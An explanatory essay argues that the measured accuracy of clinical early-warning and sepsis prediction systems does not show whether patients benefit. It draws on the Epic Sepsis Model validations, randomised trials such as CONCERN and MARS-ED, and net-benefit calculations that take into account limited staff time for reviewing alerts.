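# Why accuracy alone does not define success for clinical AI in use: the effect of staffing, shifts and emergencies

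## From an AI output to a patient's outcome

Clinical AI is software that uses a patient's records or scans to estimate whether the patient has a disease or is likely to develop one. Early-warning systems monitor hospital patients' records and alert staff when someone is likely to deteriorate, for instance through sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or cardiac arrest. AI triage devices flag scans that may show an urgent finding, such as bleeding in the brain, so that a radiologist reads them sooner. Staff receive the AI output as a risk score, an alert, a flag on a scan or written advice, but they still have to provide the treatment.

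Developers usually report how accurately a system sorts patients in stored data. Mirugwe (2026) argues in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* that we can infer little from this figure about what happens at the bedside. A patient benefits only if someone sees the output, has time to respond and responds soon enough. These conditions vary with the number of staff on duty, the hour and whatever else is happening in the hospital. So in which hospitals, at what hours and at what staffing levels does an AI system improve care, and how would anyone know?

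### What accuracy measures

Suppose an early-warning system watches 1,000 ward patients, 50 of whom deteriorate. The table shows invented results.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system does not flag, here 760 of 950, or 80%. A nurse who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is that this patient has the condition. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 45 of 235, or 19%. It depends on how common the condition is. If the same system monitored 1,000 healthier patients, of whom only 10 deteriorated, it would flag 9 of them along with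 198 others, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 4%.

Most early-warning systems calculate a score, and the hospital picks a threshold above which the score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more of the patients who will deteriorate but causes more false alarms. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of threshold as a medical judgement about the harm of each kind of error. For example, doctors who intervene at a 10% risk accept up to nine unnecessary interventions for every necessary one.

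Two further measures describe the system's scores. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the system scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The invented ward has 47,500 possible pairs of one patient who deteriorated and one who did not. An AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the system gave the patient who deteriorated the higher score in 42,750 of those pairs. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% deteriorate. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. When Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women, its AUROC was 0.91, but 23% more tumours were malignant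 than it had predicted.

None of this is enough to decide whether a hospital should use a system. According to Van Calster and colleagues, no AUROC value shows that a model is useful, and good calibration adds little, because neither measure includes the consequences of a right or wrong prediction. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can harm patients while its measured accuracy stays high, because its predictions can be self-fulfilling. If doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts that a patient is beyond help, the patient dies and the prediction counts as correct.

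### Who receives an alert

On a hospital ward, bedside nurses measure vital signs and give treatment, and a charge nurse runs the shift and assigns patients to nurses. Physicians, often residents still in specialist training, order tests and drugs. Many hospitals also have a rapid response team, a group with critical-care skills that goes to ward patients who are getting worse. *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* explains that specialists divide this system into an afferent limb, in which ward staff recognise the problem and call for help, and an efferent limb, in which the team responds. Early-warning systems belong mainly to the afferent limb.

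Hospitals route the alerts differently. CHARTwatch, an early-warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, sends them to a phone carried by each physician team and to the charge nurse's phone, and the palliative care team gets a daily email listing newly high-risk patients (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022, *From compute to care*). At Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea, the attending physician and the ward's nurse station receive a text message at the same moment (Jang, Yoo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients*). *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, 2021) describes Stanford wards where physicians spend the day moving between units with mobile devices while nurses stay in one unit. Physicians and nurses there may well see the same flag at different times.

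Staff also change during the day, and at each shift handover the outgoing staff tell the incoming staff what they know about each patient. *Evaluation of antibiotic escalation in response to nurse-driven inpatient sepsis screen* describes a hospital where the outgoing and incoming nurses go through a sepsis checklist together for every patient at 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. If the result is positive, the nurse starts blood tests and notifies the physician, but cannot give antibiotics until a physician orders them.

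### The steps after the output appears

An alert that a patient is about to deteriorate has to reach someone. CHARTwatch updates its scores hourly and the Stanford model every 15 minutes, so even a perfect score can be slightly out of date when it arrives. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes five forms of delivery: a pop-up that staff must dismiss, a score on a dashboard, a worklist of high-risk patients, a prompt linked to a set of orders, and a message to a team. A dashboard doesn't interrupt anyone but is easy to overlook. A pop-up is hard to miss, but it interrupts work, and staff tire of it if the threshold is too low.

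Whoever notices the output must then judge whether it is right, and many alerts go no further. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that in a children's intensive care unit, 895 automated sepsis alerts led to 503 completed nurse checks, of which the nurses scored only 40 as positive. A lot of human sorting therefore happens between an alert and a treatment. The drop from 895 to 40 does not measure missed chances to help, because a good share of the other alerts were presumably false alarms.

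Staff may believe an alert and still not take the planned action. Pou-Prom and colleagues checked whether nurses took vital signs every four hours after a CHARTwatch alert, as the hospital's response plan required. Nurses did so after 65% of alerts in the first months and after 74% about a year later. This is a narrow test, since nurses can take vital signs on schedule without anyone changing the treatment.

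Staff who respond to an alert may not do so quickly. TREWS, a sepsis early-warning system, generated 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that staff eventually entered an evaluation for 89% of them, but for only 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. The Stanford team tested its model on predicting events 6 to 18 hours ahead. Holdsworth explains that clinicians wanted this much notice because less than six hours' warning would leave too little time for a useful response. On this harder task, the AUROC was 0.70.

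Last of all, the treatment has to work. Some patients die despite prompt and correct care.

These losses multiply. The example below starts with 1,000 patients who will deteriorate. Its percentages are invented, and each applies to the patients who remain from the line above.

| Step | Share who pass | Patients remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The system flags the patient | 90% | 900 |
| The alert reaches a member of staff | 95% | 855 |
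| That person notices it | 80% | 684 |
| They judge it correct | 75% | 513 |
| Someone acts | 80% | 410 |
| The action comes in time | 70% | 287 |
| The action works | 50% | 144 |

The share of patients who benefit is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.50, or about 0.14. A system with 90% sensitivity therefore helps about 14% of the patients it is meant to help, although no single step looks disastrous. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the number who benefit from 144 to 160 per 1,000. Raising the share of timely actions from 70% to 90% would instead increase it to 185, with the model unchanged.

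Even 144 overstates what the system adds, because nurses also find deteriorating patients without software. If they would have rescued 60 of these 144 patients anyway, the system adds 84 rescues. Measuring this effect requires comparing care with and without the system.

Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, simulated losses of this kind for a real model at Stanford Hospital. The model estimated the risk of death within 12 months and prompted staff to offer advance care planning, a conversation about the care that a seriously ill patient would want. The researchers built 5,000 simulated days from 178 real admissions. In their best case, every correct flag led to a completed conversation. When staff had time for only one conversation a day, just under half of the best-case benefit remained. When staff could manage three a day,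 but 10% of patients declined and each conversation took two days on average to complete, 66% remained. The predictions were equally good in every scenario. The researchers measured benefit in health spending, which they acknowledge is a convenient stand-in, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. A planning conversation can usually wait a day, but delays of that length would probably do far more harm after a sepsis alert.

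### When the steps depend on each other

The multiplication above uses one average for each step, but in practice several of these rates fall together on a busy night. Suppose that on calm nights staff notice 95% of alerts and act in time on 90% of those they pursue, while on busy nights the figures are 65% and 50%. With equal numbers of patients on each kind of night, the averages are still 80% and 70%, as in the table. But the system now helps 219 of every 1,000 deteriorating patients on calm nights and 83 on busy ones. The overall result, 151, is close to the earlier 144 but far from the result on either kind of night.

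The model's accuracy also affects the later steps. A hospital that lowers the alert threshold to gain sensitivity gets more false alarms, and staff who see many false alarms stop trusting alarms, including the true ones. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a scoping review, found this failure repeatedly in medication alerts. It found clinical benefit mainly where the output led straight to one simple action, and more mixed results for sepsis systems, whose alerts pass through several people.

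Holdsworth objects that evaluations that follow a single line from alert to clinician to outcome leave out how physicians and nurses talk to each other, whether they share a view of the patient's risk, and what new habits develop around the software. The objection is fair. At St. Michael's, for example, charge nurses get a twice-daily email of risk groups and use it to assign nurses for the next 12-hour shift, trying to give high-risk patients to more experienced nurses. A patient could benefit from that without anyone responding to an alert. The chain is still useful as a list of steps to study, but only 4.7% of the records in the scoping review reported verified measures of workflow or process.

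### Moderators, mediators and confounders

Finding out when a system works requires sorting the surrounding conditions by the role each one plays. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024) set out the standard distinctions in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, and a night on a ward can illustrate them.

A moderator is a condition that changes how large the AI's effect is. For example, the same alert might go to two wards at 3 a.m. On one, a nurse with four patients reaches the bedside in minutes, while on the other, a nurse with ten patients arrives after an hour. If adding alerts saves more lives on the first ward than on the second, staffing moderates the effect.

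A mediator is a step through which the AI has its effect. For example, an alert at 3 a.m. might lead a physician to order antibiotics at 3:30 instead of 6:00, and the earlier dose might save the patient. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to AI alerts or usual care. In the alert group, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving in the emergency department, compared with about 60% in the usual-care group. This result links the alerts to faster treatment, but separate evidence is needed to show whether the faster treatment saved lives.

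A confounder influences both what a study compares and the outcome, so it can create a false association. Severity of illness is the usual confounder, because staff hurry to the patients who look worst. Jang and colleagues studied 830 ward patients in Pusan whose scores had crossed the alert threshold. Of the 489 for whom physicians actively intervened, 38.2% died in hospital, compared with 1.8% of the 341 whom they only observed. Physicians had intervened for the patients who were already most likely to die, so these figures don't show that responding to an alert is deadly. The study also counted formal decisions to forgo life support as interventions, and these covered 194 patients. Without those patients, the death rate in the intervention group is still 20% (60 of 295), so counting these decisions explains only part of the gap.

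The same problem can distort staffing comparisons. Charge nurses at St. Michael's try to match experienced nurses with high-risk patients, so a simple tally there could show more deaths among experienced nurses' patients, even if those nurses gave better care.

Schuler and colleagues point out that the same variable can be a moderator in one setting and a mediator in another, and that researchers generally cannot tell which it is from statistics. They have to decide beforehand from what they know of the work. For example, the number of nurses on duty when an alert arrives is a moderator. But if the hospital uses the risk scores to move nurses to the sickest patients, staffing becomes a mediator, because it is one of the ways the AI affects patients. An analysis that held staffing constant would then remove part of the effect it was meant to measure.

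## Accurate models that did and did not help patients

### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018, Epic Systems, whose records software runs in many American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model, an early-warning system that hundreds of hospitals installed. It uses the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares the AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported with the 0.63 that outside researchers found in 38,455 hospitalisations. That outside validation, published in 2021, also found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. The American research institute NHLBI notes that Epic had defined sepsis by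 the care that patients received, while the validation used official diagnostic criteria.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later tested whether the model's warnings came before staff had noticed the problem themselves. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* covers 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The researchers took the highest score each patient reached before a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The latest cut-off was discharge, the next was when the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, and the earliest was the first sign that staff were already acting, meaning an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps show how severe sepsis is).

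| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first test or treatment order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

When the researchers used the blood culture order alone as the cut-off, the AUROC was 0.53. Both 0.47 and 0.53 are about what random guessing would give.

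The model's AUROC was 0.87, which measures how well it ranked patients by risk. Its sensitivity was 79% when every score was counted and 20% when only scores from before staff had ordered anything were counted. Commentators often misquote these figures. Mirugwe, for instance, writes that the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, which mistakes the AUROC for the sensitivity.

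The most likely explanation is that the model's score reflected the staff's own suspicion. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The order goes into the record and raises the score, so the doctor gets an alert about something she already suspects. The first version of the model even used antibiotics as a predictor. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models that used only administrative data and the care team's activity, without vital signs, laboratory results or notes, came close to the published results of models with full records.

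The Epic model's reliance on clinicians' orders probably doesn't explain the whole drop. An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data, a median of 22 orders in the record instead of 79. It may also bias the comparison, because patients without sepsis have their whole hospital stay to reach a high score, while patients with sepsis have only the time before the cut-off. To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Roughly 0.09 of the Epic model's drop of 0.15 could therefore come from the earlier cut-off, and the rest from its reliance on orders. However, lactate was the first order in 47% of cases, and some hospitals order it as routine screening, so the earliest cut-off may fall before anyone suspected sepsis. Even so, a doctor who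 waited for the Epic model's alert would have gained very little.

Alerts also came late outside Michigan. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023, where the median lead time of the alerts was 0 minutes. Epic has disputed the wider conclusion. In the Becker's Hospital Review article *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, a spokesperson said that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and had published evidence of benefit to patients. That reply gives considerable support to the view that accuracy isn't decisive, since it attributes the same model's usefulness to the workflow.

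### The updated model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model (gradient-boosted trees), and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 emergency and inpatient visits in four American health systems, one of which contributed six hospitals. They set the threshold at each site so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases.

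| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC before sepsis criteria were met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The new version improves on the old one, which ran silently on the same patients and had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. The new version is also nearly as accurate when the researchers count only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, a test the old version failed.

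The site with the highest AUROC did not have the most useful alerts. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the highest AUROC, but an alert there was less likely to be correct than one in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common. Michigan had the lowest AUROC but the longest lead over clinicians. At Emory, in Atlanta, the AUROC was 0.90 and the median lead was under an hour and a half. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Such cases may be easier to rank, but they leave less time to alert staff before they recognise the sepsis themselves, since they are already examining the new patient.

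The lead times apply only to patients the model caught. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that window. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The accuracy figures therefore leave out the patients who became septic fastest and presumably had the least time to spare.

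A model can predict the official onset of sepsis very well and still give its warning after the best time to treat, because the official onset may itself come too late. Wong and colleagues, like many developers, used Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires signs of organ dysfunction. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians who read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The true gap may be smaller, because decisions are easier on paper than on a ward.

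Wong and colleagues did not study whether the new version saves lives.

### What happened in randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients, wards or hospitals get the AI system, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Many trials of early-warning systems randomise whole groups of patients, called clusters, because staff who see alerts for one patient may change how they treat the patient in the next bed. In four trials, staff received different kinds of output, and the results differed.

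| Trial | Setting | What staff received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMET | 10,422 visits to an 85-bed heart ward in Virginia | A display of each patient's risk over time | No improvement in hours free of deterioration |
| CONCERN | About 60,000 admissions to 74 units in two health systems | A green, yellow or red risk category | In-hospital deaths of 0.55%, against 0.95% with usual care |
| Thai sepsis trial | One emergency department | A real-time sepsis alert | 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, against 60% |
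| MARS-ED | Patients seen by internal medicine specialists in Maastricht | A risk score | Treatment plans changed for 1 of 644 patients |

*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) found that CoMET's scores did carry information: patients whose risk score spiked stayed in hospital for an average of 6.8 days, twice as long as the others. But displaying the scores did not reduce deterioration, defined as death, cardiac arrest, emergency surgery, emergency intubation or an emergency transfer to intensive care. The hospital had trained its staff to use the display but did not require any particular response to it.

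This negative result is weaker evidence than it looks. Keim-Malpass and colleagues randomised groups of beds, but clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and the analysis excluded those patients. Clinicians tended to move sicker patients to the beds with displays. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of randomised trials, judged the trial to be at high risk of bias for this reason. The transfers also suggest that staff valued the display, which makes it less likely that they ignored it.

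CONCERN has the most striking result, a fall in deaths from 0.95% to 0.55%. NEJM Journal Watch calculates that this means one more patient survived for every 250 admitted. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death at any given moment was 36% lower, and Liu's summary for JournalFeed gives a confidence interval of 22% to 47%. The system tracks how often and when nurses check on a patient and write in the record. Nurses often sense that someone is getting worse before the vital signs show it, and they respond by checking more often. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the model turns this extra attention into an hourly risk score.

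The trial's other results need careful interpretation. Early reports said that hospital stays were 11% shorter, but according to Yin and colleagues the corrected figure is 4%. Unexpected transfers to intensive care increased by 24.9% on the trial's measure. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* attributes this to earlier escalation, and the drop in deaths makes that explanation plausible. A study that counted intensive care transfers as failures, as CoMET did, might have scored the increase as harm. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) add in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* that CONCERN ran largely in the environment where its developers built it, so we don't yet know whether it would do as well elsewhere.

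The alert in the Thai trial had a narrower purpose. If the alert alone caused the difference of eight percentage points, staff gave one more patient antibiotics within an hour for every 12 or 13 patients with sepsis. The evidence on average waits is less clear. Yin and colleagues combined this trial with another that measured time to antibiotics after arrival, and estimated that alerts shortened the average wait by 11%, but the interval around this estimate ran from 49% shorter to 56% longer. They treat the estimate cautiously because a few very long waits can distort an average and the Thai researchers had not adjusted the waiting times for clustering. In the other trial, a pharmacist was notified with each alert, so its result doesn't isolate the software's effect.

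MARS-ED is the clearest case of an accurate model that did not help patients. Its score, RISKINDEX, had an AUROC of 0.84 and predicted patients' outcomes at least as well as clinicians' intuition. But ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar with and without the score. A subgroup of clinicians rated its added value as low. Clinicians changed the plan for only one of 644 patients, so the score could hardly have affected outcomes.

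### What differed besides accuracy

The difference between displays and alerts does not explain all the results. Staff can overlook a display more easily than an alert, which could explain the results of CoMET and the Thai trial, but CONCERN helped patients even though it also presented risk on a display.

Whether recipients learn anything new from the output may be a better explanation. Both CONCERN and the first Epic model drew on signs of clinicians' concern. This was a flaw in Epic's model because the alert often went to people who had already ordered the tests. CONCERN showed nurses' worries, which they had expressed only through their behaviour, to the whole care team, including physicians who might not have known about them. The value of the same kind of data can therefore depend on who sees the result. In Maastricht, specialists were already assessing the patient when they saw the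 score, and they seem to have learned little from it. This explanation is a hypothesis, since none of the trials varied who received the output.

An output is also easier to act on when it suggests a specific treatment. A sepsis alert in an emergency department points to antibiotics, which staff can start quickly. A rising risk on a heart ward could mean any of a dozen problems, and someone has to work out which. However, CONCERN helped patients even though its colour categories don't name a treatment.

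Mirugwe offers another explanation after comparing the first Epic model with TREWS, the sepsis system for which staff in five hospitals evaluated most alerts. The developers of TREWS worked with nurses and intensive care doctors from the start, and Mirugwe believes this was a major factor in its better results, which included lower sepsis mortality. But Mirugwe acknowledges that the two systems also differed in their training data, what they predicted and the support hospitals gave them.

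Comparing single trials can't settle the matter, because the patients, the outcomes and the standard of ordinary care all differed, and chance plays a part too. Yin and colleagues searched for every randomised trial of hospital monitoring systems outside intensive care and found 28. Their main analysis of deaths combined the six that were similar enough, with 13,716 observations. For systems based on predictive models, the odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of 0.61 to 2.31. For systems based on simple rules, the odds were 0.91 times those under standard care, with an interval of 0.35 to 2.30. These ranges are so wide that either type of system might prevent many deaths or lead to some extra ones. The main analysis left out CONCERN, which mixed intensive care with ordinary wards, so it doesn't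 contradict that trial. No trial has compared the two types directly, and this analysis gives little support for choosing a system because its algorithm is more sophisticated.

### The case for better accuracy

Many developers would draw the opposite lesson from this record, that early-warning systems have disappointed because they were not accurate enough. Kim and colleagues make this argument in their protocol for VITAL-MD, a Korean trial of a cardiac arrest predictor. They cite a Cochrane review that found conventional warning scores and rapid response systems may make little or no difference to cardiac arrests or deaths on adult wards. In their view, a main reason is poor prediction. Most alerts are false, so staff become overloaded and stop trusting them, and the hospital directs scarce attention to the wrong patients. If this is right, slow or missing responses are largely caused by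 bad models, and accuracy and human response should not be treated as separate problems.

Existing systems differ enough in accuracy to make this plausible. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, by Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, compared six scores on 362,926 admissions to seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Three were commercial AI products and three were points scores that a nurse can work out by hand from vital signs. AUROCs ranged from 0.757 for MEWS, a points score, to 0.895 for eCART, an AI model. NEWS, another points score, reached 0.829, higher than the 0.808 of the Epic Deterioration Index, a widely available AI product.

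These seemingly modest gaps in AUROC mean very different workloads. When Edelson and colleagues set thresholds that gave all six scores about the same sensitivity, the positive predictive value was 17.3% for eCART (about 5 false alarms for every true one) and 6.3% for the Epic index (about 15). Compared with NEWS, eCART would have flagged 41,540 fewer patients and missed only 66 more deteriorations. A better score can also give earlier warning. At a higher threshold, the median warning time was 11 hours for eCART and one hour for the Epic index.

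In the invented example of 1,000 deteriorating patients, a system with 90% sensitivity helped 144, and perfect sensitivity raised that only to 160. That calculation held everything else constant, but the developers argue that the other steps would change too. Suppose staff trusted a model with few false alarms so much that they noticed 95% of its alerts instead of 80%, and judged 95% of the true ones correct instead of 75%. The number helped would rise from 144 to 216 with no change in sensitivity. Earlier warnings would help more patients still by giving staff time to act.

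Developers at the University of California San Diego built a sepsis model that labels doubtful cases as indeterminate instead of raising an alarm. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, each nurse received an average of only 1.65 alerts a month. After the hospital introduced the model, the death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points, and staff completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments more often. However, the study compared 705 days before the launch with 145 days after it, and other changes in care during that time could explain some or all of the improvement.

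The randomised trials support part of this argument. They don't suggest that false alarms are harmless, and a system with too many will probably fail however well a hospital organises its response. But false alarms can't easily explain the MARS-ED result, because the score was accurate and the clinicians who saw it still changed almost nothing. They also don't obviously explain the result of CoMET, which showed the risk on a display and did not require anyone to respond.

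The steps that follow an alert also limit how many patients even a perfect model can help. Suppose the model in the invented example never made a mistake, and staff always noticed and believed its alerts. If 95% of alerts still reached someone, staff acted on 80% of those, 70% of the actions came in time and half of those worked, the system would help 266 of the 1,000 patients. That is a big improvement on 144, and a hospital should want it. Helping the other 734 would take more staff, faster responses or better treatments, although a model that warned earlier could help some of them.

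The same distinction applies to language models, which can suggest a diagnosis in conversation instead of giving a score. Mirugwe cites a 2025 analysis of 83 studies in which generative AI models made the correct diagnosis 52.1% of the time, 15.8 percentage points less often than expert physicians. Newer models have replaced the ones in those studies, so the figure is mostly of historical interest. Even if the newer models are much more accurate, only studies in working clinics can show whether clinicians ask for their advice, whether they follow it and whether patients do better as a result.

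One direct way to test whether a more accurate model helps patients is to replace a weak model with a better one, leave the workflow alone and measure patient outcomes. The four health systems that adopted the second version of Epic's sepsis model did almost exactly this. Staff were already receiving alerts from the old version, and Wong and colleagues report that only the model triggering them changed. The positive predictive value roughly doubled at a fixed sensitivity. If false alarms were the main obstacle, staff should have responded to more alerts and responded sooner, and fewer patients should have died. The study was not designed to measure deaths, and Wong and colleagues call for research that does.

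## How many alerts staff can act on

The second version of Epic's sepsis model still raised about three to seven false alarms for every true one. On a ward, each alert, true or false, gives someone a new task, which takes time from giving medicines, admitting new patients and looking after the people staff already know to be sick.

### One night's alerts

Suppose a night team looks after 200 patients, 10 of whom have a condition such as early sepsis. An early-warning system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 8 of these 10 patients and 19 of the other 190. For each of the 27 alerts, someone has to read the record, go to the bedside and decide whether to call a physician. If each review takes 15 minutes, all 27 take nearly seven hours. The team has two hours left after its other duties, which is enough for 8 reviews.

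If the team reviews alerts in the order they arrive until time runs out, it is effectively choosing at random with respect to risk. It reviews 8 of the 27 alerts, so on average it reaches about 2.4 of the 10 sick patients, and the other 5.6 reviews are of patients without the condition. The system's sensitivity is still 80%, and a validation study on this ward would report it correctly.

A more sensitive model would hardly help this team. If the system flagged all 10 sick patients, there would be 29 alerts, and 8 random reviews would reach 2.8 of those patients on average. Halving the number of false alerts instead would raise that to 3.7. This supports the developers who blame false alarms for wasting scarce attention. The kind of accuracy also matters, because extra sensitivity does little for a team that can't keep up with its current alerts.

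### Net benefit with and without a time limit

Sensitivity can't show this loss because it counts alerts, whether or not anyone reviews them. Net benefit can show it. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives the formula:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, n the number of patients and p the risk at which a clinician would act. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* describes p as the risk at which the decision maker is indifferent between intervening and doing nothing. At p = 0.1, each false positive subtracts one-ninth of what a true positive adds.

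If the team could review every alert, the net benefit would be 8/200 − (19/200) × (0.1/0.9), or about 0.029. That is as good as finding 2.9 sick patients per 100 with no false alarms. The highest possible value is 0.05, the share of patients who are sick. Reviewing every alert would be better than reviewing nobody, which has a net benefit of 0, or reviewing all 200 patients, which has a net benefit of −0.056.

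If the team has time for only 8 reviews, the calculation should count only the patients it reaches. The net benefit is then 2.4/200 − (5.6/200) × (0.1/0.9), or about 0.009, a 70% drop for the same model and the same patients.

### Other ways to use the same two hours

The team could do better than choosing at random by reviewing the patients with the highest scores first. The hospital could also raise the alert threshold, or a second reviewer could contribute another 120 minutes. How much ranking or a higher threshold helps depends on how the scores are distributed. The table assumes that the scores of sick patients and of other patients follow bell curves of equal width, which would give this model an AUROC of 0.93.

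| Arrangement | Reviews | Sick patients reached | Others reviewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for every alert | 27 | 8.0 | 19.0 | 0.029 |
| One reviewer, random choice | 8 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 0.009 |
| Threshold raised to give 16 alerts, random choice | 8 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 0.014 |
| Threshold raised to give 8 alerts | 8 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 0.023 |
| One reviewer, highest scores first | 8 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 0.023 |
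| Two reviewers, random choice | 16 | 4.7 | 11.3 | 0.017 |
| Two reviewers, highest scores first | 16 | 6.8 | 9.2 | 0.029 |

Ranking the alerts doubles the number of sick patients reached and takes no extra staff time. It helps slightly more than adding a second reviewer who picks alerts at random. Two reviewers working from a ranked list get nearly the same net benefit as a team with time to review every alert, because the 11 alerts they skip include only about one sick patient. At p = 0.1, reviewing those 11 would barely be worth the effort.

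These figures are optimistic for two reasons. Alerts arrive through the night, so a nurse who gets one at 11 p.m. can't know whether a more urgent one will come at 4 a.m. A higher threshold avoids that problem, but the number of alerts still varies from night to night. If alerts arrive independently and average eight a night, about one night in nine will bring 12 or more, and about one in ten will bring four or fewer, leaving staff with unused time.

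The second reason is that staff may already be treating the patients with the highest scores, as often happened with the first Epic model. A team that starts at the top of such a list would spend its two hours confirming what its colleagues already know. Ranking by risk helps most when the system can leave out patients already being treated.

### Evaluating a model under limited capacity

Researchers have developed several ways to include these limits when they evaluate a model. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) gives formulas for the realized net benefit, which is the net benefit that remains under a limit, so that a hospital can calculate it before switching the model on. The paper distinguishes absolute constraints from relative ones. An absolute constraint can't be exceeded, as when an intensive care unit has only three free beds. A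 hospital can exceed a relative constraint. For example, it might convert surgical beds to intensive care beds, but only for patients at very high risk. This recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive then does more harm.

The night team might face a relative constraint if its second reviewer had to come from another busy ward. Suppose the hospital would borrow that nurse only for patients with a risk of at least 20%, so that each unnecessary review counts as a loss of a quarter of a true positive instead of a ninth. With a ranked list, the eight extra reviews would reach about 1.9 more sick patients and 6.1 patients who were not sick. They would add 0.006 to the net benefit with the usual weight of a ninth, but less than 0.002 with a weight of a quarter. The ordinary formula doesn't reflect this difference because it gives every false positive the same weight, however busy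 the night.

Jung and colleagues simulated staff who had time for only a few planning conversations a day, and compared adding capacity in the hospital with following up after discharge. Adding capacity soon brought little further benefit, because four or more patients rarely needed a conversation on the same day. When staff could hold three conversations a day, an outpatient service that completed half of the missed ones raised the benefit from about 66% to 76% of the best case. At every starting level of capacity, such a service added more benefit than time for one extra hospital conversation a day. Follow-up after discharge suits conversations that can wait, so it offers little for sepsis.

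Jung and colleagues' method probably understates the effect of limited staff time. It capped only the number of correctly flagged patients staff could help each day, so false positives used up none of the capacity. The night team, however, uses 5.6 of its 8 reviews on false alerts.

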